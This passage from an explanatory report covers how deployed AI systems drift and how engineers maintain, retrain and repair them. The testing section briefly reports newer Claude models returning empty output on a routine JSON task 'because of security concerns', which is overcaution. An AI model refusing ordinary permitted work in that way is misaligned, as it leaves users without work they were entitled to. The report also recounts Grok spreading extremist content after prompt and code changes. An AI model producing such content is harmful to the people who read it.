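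Perhaps more often, clinicians act to prevent the outcome. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with a certain blood result die under ordinary care, but only 10 die if a warning prompts early treatment. The hospital issues a warning when the predicted risk is above 20%. The first version of the model predicts 40%, clinicians respond to the warning, and 10 patients die. The second version, trained on those records, predicts 10%, so the hospital issues no warning and 40 die. The third version predicts 40% again. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar case, in which retraining alternates endlessly between two predictions and each is wrong once people have reacted to it.

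Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the problem with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). HealthDay, a medical news service, reports that the team held sensitivity at 90% when measuring the losses from retraining, meaning that the models flagged 90% of the patients who died. Specificity is the share of survivors a model correctly leaves unflagged, so a model with lower specificity raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths.

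| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a new mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second scenario, the hospital had never used the mortality model before, but another model had already altered the mortality model's training data. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, where Vaid works, explains that treatment prompted by one model's warning can also prevent a later death. The patient's record then shows the same early signs followed by survival. An engineer who examined only the mortality model's own history would not see that the other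 model had changed the data.

These figures come from simulated responses to warnings, so they show that retraining can do this damage but not how much it does in a working hospital. The makers of SPARRA, a real Scottish score for the risk of emergency admission, faced the same issue. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners could already see version 3 scores and might act on them, which could complicate developing and deploying version 4.

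Successful warnings also make an unchanged model look worse. If 40 of 100 patients would have died and clinicians save 30 of them, a prediction of 40% looks much too high. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this error in measured performance grows as the model becomes more useful. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies cases in which a model stays accurate after deployment while its use harms patients. A hospital that retrained whenever accuracy fell could damage a helpful model and leave a harmful one in place.

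To separate a model's errors from its effects, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without the warning. It could withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients, but this may put them at risk once clinicians rely on the model. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or not, which is expensive and may take years. They also discuss models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Learning such a model from ordinary records requires the strong assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

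Vaid's team recommends, at a minimum, recording when and how predictions influence care, because most remedies depend on that information. They also advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it there.

### People who absorb a model's bias

Clinicians change the outcomes, and users and operators may themselves change. The airline's agents can mislabel errors because they trust the assistant too much. Deciding before they see its proposal should remove that problem, but Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that repeated contact with a biased system can shift even the judgements people make beforehand.

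Researchers showed 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and asked whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

The network amplified the bias because the answers it was trained on were inconsistent. If labels were random but 53% of them were "sad", the most accurate strategy would be to answer "sad" every time. The network did this when the researchers trained it on random labels with that bias. When they trained it on labels that were correct apart from the same 3-point bias, its answers were also biased by 3 points. Noisy feedback can therefore turn a small bias among users into a large one in the model.

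A new group of 50 people first judged faces on their own and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, a standardised effect of 0.84, which researchers usually consider large. Other groups saw answers from people, or saw answers whose source the researchers had mislabelled.

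| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in the first and last blocks of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | AI | 50.7% → 61.4% |
| Neural network | Another person | 50.5% → 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% → 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No reliable change |

Both the network's stronger bias and the label "AI" increased its influence. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 11% of disagreements with people they knew were human.

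In another task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of a field of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the answer by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong.

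Glickman and Sharot repeated this experiment with new groups of 50, who each worked with only one algorithm for longer, and found larger effects in both directions. They also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and found that 85% of its pictures of financial managers showed White men. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a White man from a set of six faces as the probable financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The rate didn't rise among those who saw abstract patterns instead. The researchers replicated this result in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

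The face experiment ran only one cycle of the feedback loop. The first group had a bias of about 3 points, and the group that worked with the network had an average bias of about 6 points, so a naive estimate of *k* would be 2. Nobody trained a second network on the new group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept growing. Participants in the first group became less biased with practice, which could slow the growth. The researchers also don't know how long the learned bias lasts.

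This weakens the airline's otherwise sensible safeguard of having agents judge refunds without seeing the assistant's answer. Agents who have worked with the assistant for months may still make the same mistakes it does. The labels would be more independent if they came from people who haven't used the assistant, or from records such as whether the payment reached the passenger.

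## What do maintenance engineers adjust, and why do some repairs fail?

Suppose the payment records show that the airline's assistant mishandles one refund in ten. A maintenance engineer still has to find out why, choose something to change and judge whether the change worked. The repair is also an update, so it can have side effects.

### Watching a system that changes

Most of the evidence about this work comes from interviews. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who looked after chatbots, self-driving vehicles, financial models and other systems. Six described a rota in which one engineer is on call for a model, usually for a week or two. That engineer opens a ticket for every complaint or failure and ends the shift with a report on what broke and how the team fixed it.

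Monitoring software alerts the engineer when a number leaves its expected range, for example when data that should cover 50 American states covers only 40. The engineers found it difficult to choose this range. If it is too narrow, the software sends many false alarms. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and another said that new colleagues "freak out" on their first two shifts because they don't yet know which alerts matter.

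Some faults trigger no alert. One engineer recalled a change to training code that mistakenly swapped two variables. The model's accuracy in training was still high, and a colleague found the mistake only by reading the code. Feedback from real use can also come too late to help. Another engineer always waited at least two weeks for it. With that delay, the airline would be halfway through April before it had any feedback on the April version.

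A system can also change when its engineers have released nothing. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. The firm released three updates that affected Zara's behaviour, but the largest jump in quality came around 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent one. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether someone had made an unlogged change, the supplier had altered the underlying model without renaming it, or the mix of candidates had shifted. Supplier changes are a particular risk for companies that rent their models. *You've Changed* (2025) notes that these updates are often unannounced and can break prompts tuned for the old version.

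Zhang and Esposito also calculated how quickly a check goes out of date. Let *P* be the variance of the estimate just after a check, and *q* the variance that unexplained changes add each week. After *h* weeks without another check, the uncertainty is √(*P* + *qh*). For Zara, the uncertainty grows as large as the largest change measured around an update after about five weeks, and engineers could then no longer tell whether a change that large had happened. This figure is rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches of recordings are too few to measure the drift precisely. Most of the unexplained movement came in a single step, so engineers shouldn't treat the formula as a smooth forecast.

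If a check costs *c*, κ measures the cost of being uncertain, and *q* is the rate of drift, the best interval between checks is approximately √(2*c* ÷ κ*q*) when each check is precise. A system that drifts four times as fast therefore needs checking twice as often. Companies seem to set their schedules less formally. None of Shankar's interviewees reported a scientific way of deciding how often to retrain, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind".

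### Choosing which feedback to trust

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. Seventeen collected feedback from users, but several doubted the value of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One worked on legal research, where an answer can go wrong in many specific ways and a thumbs-down doesn't show which one occurred. Some teams therefore add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction.

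Engineers and users may also disagree about what counts as a fault. A researcher working on voice assistants for cars described tests in which the assistant did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and said it was just what they wanted. An engineer risks removing something people like by treating this behavior as a failure, or reinforcing a misunderstanding by treating it as a success.

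Engineers usually receive more complaints than they can investigate. Shankar's interviewees put tickets in a shared queue and tagged the urgent ones, and one looked into the queue only after seeing systematic mistakes that affected many customers. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it makes rare, serious faults less likely to get attention. If 300 passengers complain about slow replies and six about a missing cash refund, the slow replies will probably come first. At one small company, three people met weekly to review every failed prediction. Analysts then collected similar cases and added them to the tests for later versions.

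Scores from paid reviewers can mislead engineers too. One person scored all of Zara's early recordings, and a second joined in May. On the same batches, the second gave quality scores 0.79 standard deviations lower. From 9 May to 10 August, quality rose by 0.48 standard deviations on the first reviewer's scale, but the stricter reviewer's scores pulled the average down by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (the figures are rounded). An engineer who looked only at the average would have thought the agent had barely improved.

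A single correction for strictness would not have solved this, because the second reviewer was harsher about delays but reported fewer critical failures. Zhang and Esposito recommend that two reviewers score part of every batch, so engineers can compare the reviewers on the same material. They give the same advice for AI judges, since a new version of a judge may be stricter or more lenient than the last.

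### What engineers can change

The table compares the main adjustments. The times are rough and leave out the work of finding the fault.

| Adjustment | Speed | Reach | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter or fixed rule | Hours | Every output that matches the rule, including good ones | Easy to delete, but other parts may depend on it |
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that uses the prompt | Easy, if someone kept the old wording |
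| Reweight the feedback or training data | No effect until the next training run | Potentially any behaviour | Needs the old weights or another training run |
| Retrain or fine-tune | Hours to days, plus testing | Potentially any behaviour | Needs the old weights |
| Roll back | Minutes to about a day | Everything the update changed, including its improvements | Release the newer version again |

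Many teams work mainly with the first two. Van der Maden's participants mostly rented their models, so they could change a model's prompt or the documents it received, but not its weights. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, likewise found that teams achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better algorithms.

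Filters are popular because they work quickly. One of Shankar's interviewees had a model that failed to recognise the Egyptian president, whose name has many spellings. Relabelling the training data would have taken too long, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Another team's customer-support chatbot made up opening hours, so the team blocked every suggested reply that contained a time of day.

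A filter like that also blocks correct answers. Suppose the airline's assistant quotes a baggage fee 10,000 times a month and gets it wrong 500 times. If an engineer replaces every reply containing a fee with a link to the price list, the 500 errors disappear, along with 9,500 correct answers. Complaints about wrong fees stop, so the repair looks successful. If a later version of the model gets nearly every fee right, nobody will notice, because passengers never see those answers.

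Filters therefore tend to accumulate. One engineer told Shankar's team that removing them was too risky, even after the model had improved, because it might cause failures elsewhere. A new model may then run with rules written for an old model's faults.

Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training. Suppose 20 of the airline's 1,000 training examples concern split bookings, and an engineer counts each of them five times. Their share rises from 2% to about 9%, and the share of all other examples falls from 98% to about 91%. The engineer can calculate those shares exactly but can't calculate what the model will learn from them. Cursor repaired its coding model in a related way, by changing how the reward scored broken commands and missing edits.

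In Shankar's interviews, companies retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months. One company retrained daily so that no model would be out of date for more than a day. Frequent retraining helps only if correct labels arrive equally fast, so several teams paid people to label recent data.

Several engineers also kept an older or simpler model ready in case the current one failed. A rollback is often the safest response to a serious fault because engineers know how the old version behaves. But the rest of the system may have changed since that version was in use. If the airline has rewritten its prompt to suit the April model, restoring the March weights creates a combination it may never have tested.

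### The engineers' own feedback loop

Users react to the model's outputs. After each change, engineers measure those reactions and use the result to choose the next change. This second feedback loop can drift even when users report their experiences honestly, because the engineers have chosen which measurement to use.

In Shankar's interviews, experienced teams agreed on a product measure, such as the share of visitors who subscribe, and released a change widely only if that measure improved. This was sensible because a more accurate model may not be useful to anyone, but a product measure can still reward the wrong thing.

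For example, the airline might want fewer conversations to end with a human agent. In March, 2,000 of every 10,000 passengers reach one. An engineer edits the prompt so that the assistant offers more help before handing over, and the number falls to 1,200. If 300 of the 800 who no longer reach an agent got their answer from the assistant and 500 gave up, the measure still counts all 800 as successes. The engineer may then have the assistant offer even more help before handing over. The 500 who gave up also never speak to the agents who would have logged their problems.

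Averages can also hide damage from a repair. Zara's release of 12 April introduced a new voice model, rewritten speech software and a large revision of the prompt. From the two batches before the release to the two after it, the overall quality index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the share of interviews with a critical failure, such as a lost connection or badly mismatched sound and picture, rose by 4.7 percentage points. Reviewers' general impression also got worse.

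Zhang and Esposito do not claim that the release caused these changes. Four batches are too few for a reliable test, and the software that recorded the interviews had a fault that could overwrite the first recording with a second when a candidate reconnected. Some of the critical failures may therefore have been recording errors, which repairing the agent would not have removed.

Reviewers' findings arrived about every two weeks, but the firm changed the live agent only three times in five months. More frequent reviews would not have helped much if nobody was ready to act on them. Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation cannot reduce the losses from failures if the repair schedule is the same whatever the evaluation finds. No entry in Zara's change log mentions a reviewer's finding, so it is unclear how often the reviews led to repairs.

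### A bad score rarely identifies its cause

Seventeen of van der Maden's 19 participants struggled to turn test results into improvements. In one case, a woman testing a chatbot told its developers it was patronising. They accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

A precise score may be no more helpful. Another team measured "groundedness", or whether a chatbot's answers were based on the documents it had retrieved. One member asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that the team would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score could get the product withdrawn.

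Diagnosis is hard because several parts of the system contribute to each answer. Testing every combination is rarely practical, and changing one component at a time can miss a fault that two components cause together. Engineers under time pressure often start with the prompt because it is the easiest part to change, which may remove the symptom without fixing the cause.

Some known faults remain unfixed because they are diagnosed too late. One participant said that colleagues who heard about problems near the end of development decided to release the product anyway and deal with the problems later. In his experience, nobody then invested in fixing them.

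### Grok's prompt changes

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible bypassed the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

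The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

Grok failed again less than two months later. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Late on 7 July, the company also updated some of the code that runs before Grok receives its input. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

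xAI's statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed the code update, which was active for 16 hours, and described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". The update had brought back old code that made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the old code put an outdated instruction into the system prompt, and this led Grok to copy the tone of the posts around it.

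The safeguards from May mainly concerned people who edited the prompt. In July, the harmful instruction apparently came in through a software update, which may not have gone through the same review. Publishing the prompts let outsiders see the "politically incorrect" instruction but didn't prevent the failure. The fault lasted for most of a day, though the monitoring team may already have been working by then.

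In a 12 July post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk instead blamed "garbage" in the foundation model, the trained model underneath Grok. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and complained that it was hard to avoid both "mechahitler" and an excessively left-wing chatbot. This difficulty resembles the overshooting loop, in which each correction pushes the system too far the other way.

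Both explanations can be true, because an instruction to copy the tone of other posts might do little harm with one model and a lot with another. To separate the causes, engineers could run the same model without the old instruction, then give that instruction to a different model. Removing the faulty code would end the immediate incident, but a weakness in the weights would remain, and another bad instruction could expose it.

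### Faults in the software around the model

A model with unchanged weights can start giving worse answers because of faults in the systems that run it. Anthropic described three such faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), after users complained about its Claude models in August and September of that year. In one, software sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model, until a routine change in how the company divided work among its servers raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. In another, a wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

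The third fault followed an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next piece of text. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The complaints seemed inconsistent because the three faults overlapped and affected different hardware at different rates. Retraining the model would not have fixed any of these faults.

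Tesla had an earlier problem of this kind in October 2021, when it withdrew a test version (10.3) of its "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance software about a day after release because some cars gave false collision warnings or braked without reason. These looked like errors by the model, but Tesla traced them to a breakdown in communication between two chips in the car, which disturbed the output of the neural networks. Tesla put the previous version back into use, released a corrected one within days and filed a recall covering 11,704 vehicles.

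It is less clear which part of the system was at fault when Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles the following month. The local school district recorded further violations after the update, so this first repair did not eliminate the behaviour. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026. The violations are weak evidence of how safely the cars drive overall, but they show why engineers need to keep counting a specific fault after releasing a fix for it.

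An engineer can often separate the two kinds of fault by replaying the same input on a test server. If the original weights give a good answer there but a bad one in the live system, the surrounding software is the likely cause. If the answer is bad in both places, the cause is more likely to be the model or its prompt. Because answers vary by chance, the engineer has to repeat the test many times. The replay must also include everything the live model received, such as retrieved documents and earlier messages.

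### How often is a fix itself faulty?

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011) provides a base rate for failed repairs in ordinary software. It examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes for faults found after release were wrong and affected users. For faults involving several operations running at once, the figure was 39%. One reason was unfamiliarity with the code, as 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved.

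If the airline released 20 independent repairs in a year and each had a 14.8% chance of being faulty, it should expect about three bad ones. The chance that all 20 were sound would be only about 4%. The rate applies most directly to filters, routing and other ordinary code, and is only a rough guide for changes to a model's weights. Those changes may well fail more often, because no one knows billions of weights the way a developer can know a file.

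In June 2026, Zara's engineers tried to help candidates whose connection had dropped, but one change created a fault in which the result depended on which of two operations finished first. Eight days later, they added a program to rescue stuck interviews. They removed it after a week because it delayed the start of each interview by ten seconds.

All this happened in testing, and the poor version never reached job candidates. Reviewers' average impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 before the decline to 3.9 at its lowest point. Scores on the detailed technical checklist hardly moved, so the checklist didn't cover whatever had annoyed the reviewers. The repairs can't explain the whole decline, which began about three weeks before the first repair and reached its lowest point after the engineers had removed the rescue program.

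### Operators who help revise the rules

Engineers who see mostly averages can learn a great deal from operators who see individual cases. This happens in factories that use predictive maintenance, in which software analyses sensor readings and warns that a machine may soon break down. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that using AI well often requires specialists to interpret its output together, adapt their work and refine the system's rules.

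In one German car manufacturer's 1,500-person chassis division, the warnings go to the plant operator, who inspects the machine and either arranges a repair or takes the warning to a meeting with other specialists. They may conclude that the warning was false or that the software missed something. Experienced operators can propose and test changes, which a more senior user approves or rejects. A small change might be a new warning threshold. If the same kind of failure keeps occurring, the company can ask the developers to retrain the system.

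Each warning therefore raises the questions of whether the machine needs maintenance and whether the warning system does. The airline could do something similar by having support agents and engineers review 20 rejected refunds together every week. An agent might recognise that eight of them involve split bookings, a pattern the engineers would miss in their monthly average.

This arrangement takes time and can be risky. The surest way to find out whether a warning is false is to ignore it, which could stop a production line. Operators will not propose such tests if they expect to be blamed for the result, so the company has to decide in advance which risks it accepts. It also has to decide when to leave the system alone, because constant retraining makes it hard to tell later which version contributed to a defective part.

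A second car factory, with about 15,000 employees, adopted predictive maintenance from the top down. Headquarters decided to control all the robots centrally and at the same time, which caused many technical problems, some of them expensive. Herrmann observes that management's rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice.

The evidence from the two factories is limited. Researchers collected it in 2016 and 2017, and the study of the chassis division included only four interviews. The evidence shows how operators and specialists can revise a system together, but not whether they made fewer errors as a result. Operators may also have absorbed some of the system's biases, so their advice needs checking against outcomes.

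### Which parts of the work can software do?

Software already does some maintenance work. Many of the companies in Shankar's study retrained their models automatically, although engineers still reviewed the results and approved each stage of a release. Three of van der Maden's participants used language models to evaluate their products' answers, while another rejected the idea because he couldn't trace how a model produced its evaluation. OpenAI's investigators used the coding agent Codex to trace the goblin habit to a reward, but people decided what to do about it.

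Automating the response to faults can create another closed loop. One company in Shankar's study was developing a model to decide which alerts its engineers should see, based on how often they had acted on similar alerts. That should reduce false alarms. But if the engineers have been ignoring a type of alert that is occasionally serious, the model will learn to hide it, and they will lose the chance to discover their mistake.

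## Can an update raise the average score and break what worked?

Engineers often judge an update by its average score, which can rise even when the update breaks many cases that used to work. Suppose the airline tests its assistant on 1,000 refund requests. The March version gets 800 right. The April version fixes 110 of the 200 failures but breaks 60 of the 800 successes, so it gets 850 right.

| | April right | April wrong | Total |
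|---|---|---|---|
| March right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| March wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the update has caused 60 negative flips, which are 6% of all requests and 7.5% of the ones people had learned to rely on. A reader couldn't tell this from the two accuracy figures alone, because they would be the same with any number of negative flips from 0 to 150.

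Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip from right to wrong, here 6%. They also showed that the randomness of training can cause negative flips, even without forgetting or new data. Two image classifiers with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate yet differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would turn about 5.2% of cases from right to wrong.

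### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Support agents who knew exactly which requests the March version got right could approve its answers to those 800 and work out the other 200 themselves, so passengers would receive no wrong answers. If the agents kept the same habits in April, they would approve 60 wrong answers and do unnecessary work on 110 requests that the assistant now gets right.

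In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with paid online workers. In a game, an AI assistant called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Workers could accept its label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label would earn nothing on average.

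To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for instance on objects that were both blue and square. The true labels were random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, the update added no new kinds of error. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For another group, Marvin made some errors where workers had learned to trust it. The first kind of update improved the team's performance, but the second made it worse than with no update until the workers had learned the new pattern of errors.

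The size of the effect depends on the payoffs. A worker who always knew when to trust Marvin would average 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after. One wrongly accepted label costs 16 cents, which cancels the extra earnings from 80 objects. If mistakes cost less, workers might earn more with the more accurate model despite its new errors. The game was also easier than real work, because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule and workers saw the result after every round.

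Bansal and colleagues also measured how many correct predictions a model keeps after ordinary retraining. They trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The new versions performed better overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the old versions' correct predictions, compared with 92.5% in the airline's example. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a much bigger change than a typical monthly update, so a typical update probably loses fewer correct predictions than these figures suggest.

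Microsoft's design guidelines advise developers to limit disruptive changes when they update an AI system and to tell users when its capabilities change. A notice that the assistant is "now more accurate" would not help the agents much, because they need to know which requests to start checking.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports the best-known measurements of version changes. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI then used in ChatGPT and has long since replaced. In one test, the models were told to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

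GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason and labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite (not prime). It was right about half the time because half of the numbers were composite. When the researchers left out the instruction, the earlier version scored 59.6% and the June version scored 51.0%. Most of the decline therefore came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to one instruction.

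The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and many readers took the result as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, whereas developers regularly change a model's behaviour through fine-tuning.

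Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. Switching from "prime" to "composite" looks like a collapse in ability on a test made up entirely of primes.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found the large drop. The two teams probably disagree because they chose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen's team sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of these have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. The March version could recognise some of these easy cases. For example, it rejected 16,450 because the number is even. Its 84% score is therefore evidence that it did some real checking, but not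 that it could test difficult numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the programming test. The June version of GPT-4 often added text around its code, and Chen's team counted these replies as failures because a computer could not run them directly. The team did not check whether the code itself was correct. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changed behaviour can harm users as much as lost capability, since software that runs the replies directly will break either way.

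GPT-4 became better at questions that require combining several facts, while GPT-3.5 became worse at them. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was improving.

### What other measurements found

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks through monthly and daily tests. Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it found as below 5%. Updates could still have caused serious disruption, because answers that became correct and answers that became wrong can nearly cancel out in an average.

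An update that barely changes average accuracy can still break many answers that were right. In *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models in the same way to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. Accuracy was 72.7% with Llama 1 and 72.9% with Llama 2, but 10.3% of the answers flipped from right to wrong and slightly more flipped the other way. When Microsoft's Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, accuracy rose by 8.3 points and only 3.1% of the answers flipped from right to wrong.

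*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studied how five versions of GPT-3.5 classified online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic. Across ten pairs of versions, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. In one dataset, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the total but 90% of the new errors. A moderator could therefore have missed much more abuse after an update without seeing a comparable fall in overall accuracy.

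Checking only the cases a model is unsure about can miss many negative flips. Ma and colleagues asked a model each question 20 times. Its answers varied more on average for flipped cases, but 63.8% of the negative flips occurred where the model had given the same answer every time. Yan and colleagues likewise found that uncertainty did not clearly separate negative flips from other images.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for newer Qwen, Llama and Gemma language models. One possible warning sign was a shift in the probability the models gave to an answer. On a coding test, it seemed to work better for the update from Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 than for the next one, although the margins of error overlapped. So a warning sign that worked for the airline's April update might not work for the May one.

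### Why prompts and software stop working

A company that rents a model usually adjusts the wording of its prompt until that version of the model behaves as required. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes such a prompt as a "behavioural specification", which the next model may interpret differently. For example, the new model might follow an instruction more literally or apply its safety rules more strictly.

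Ma's team found that the same update could help one prompt and harm another. When the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 replaced the March version, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also included two worked examples. Developers who had requested the model by its general name received the new version without notice. In 55% of the updates studied, some prompts improved while others got worse.

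These accuracy figures need some caution because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. Changes in accuracy on this set mostly reflect how readily a version calls a comment toxic, much as the prime-number test mostly measured which answer GPT-4 preferred. The ten pairs also included some models that never directly replaced each other. Even so, the people running a website that automatically hides toxic comments would notice if a new version began to flag many harmless ones.

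Rewriting the prompt can sometimes recover what an update seems to have lost. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes moving an application from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. GPT-4 worked best with short, flexible prompts and could infer what they omitted, but GPT-4.1 needed more explicit and structured instructions. The prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and the results improved significantly. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, because the newer model could do the work once the instructions changed.

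A change in the format of a reply can break software even when a person would still understand the reply. Programs often need a model's output in JSON, a standard way of labelling and arranging data. If the airline's payment system requires a field called "refund", it may reject a correct amount that arrives under another name.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of such problems across several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in an extra layer of data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The older Haiku 3.5 produced the requested JSON from a prompt with missing data, while several newer models returned an empty result because of security concerns. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the provider's systems, but chance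 variation could also explain a single failure.

Failures can accumulate when an application calls a model several times for each request. *AI Assurance* gives the example of an application that checks for safety, identifies what the user wants, rewrites the search query, generates an answer and formats it. If an update independently broke 2% of cases at each of these five steps, nearly 10% of requests that used to work would fail at one or more steps.

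*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends avoiding surprises by "pinning" the model, which means requesting a specific version instead of whichever one is current. Pinning gives a company time to prepare for the change, but only until the provider retires the version, typically within 12 to 18 months of its general release.

### Training a new version to keep the old one's correct answers

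Developers who control a model's weights can try to prevent negative flips during training. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty for mistakes on examples that the old version got right. If the extra penalty equals the ordinary one, those mistakes count double. In their tests, a moderate penalty preserved more of the old correct predictions with little loss of performance, but a stronger one began to lower performance more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by tailoring updates to individual users, though its gains varied widely between groups.

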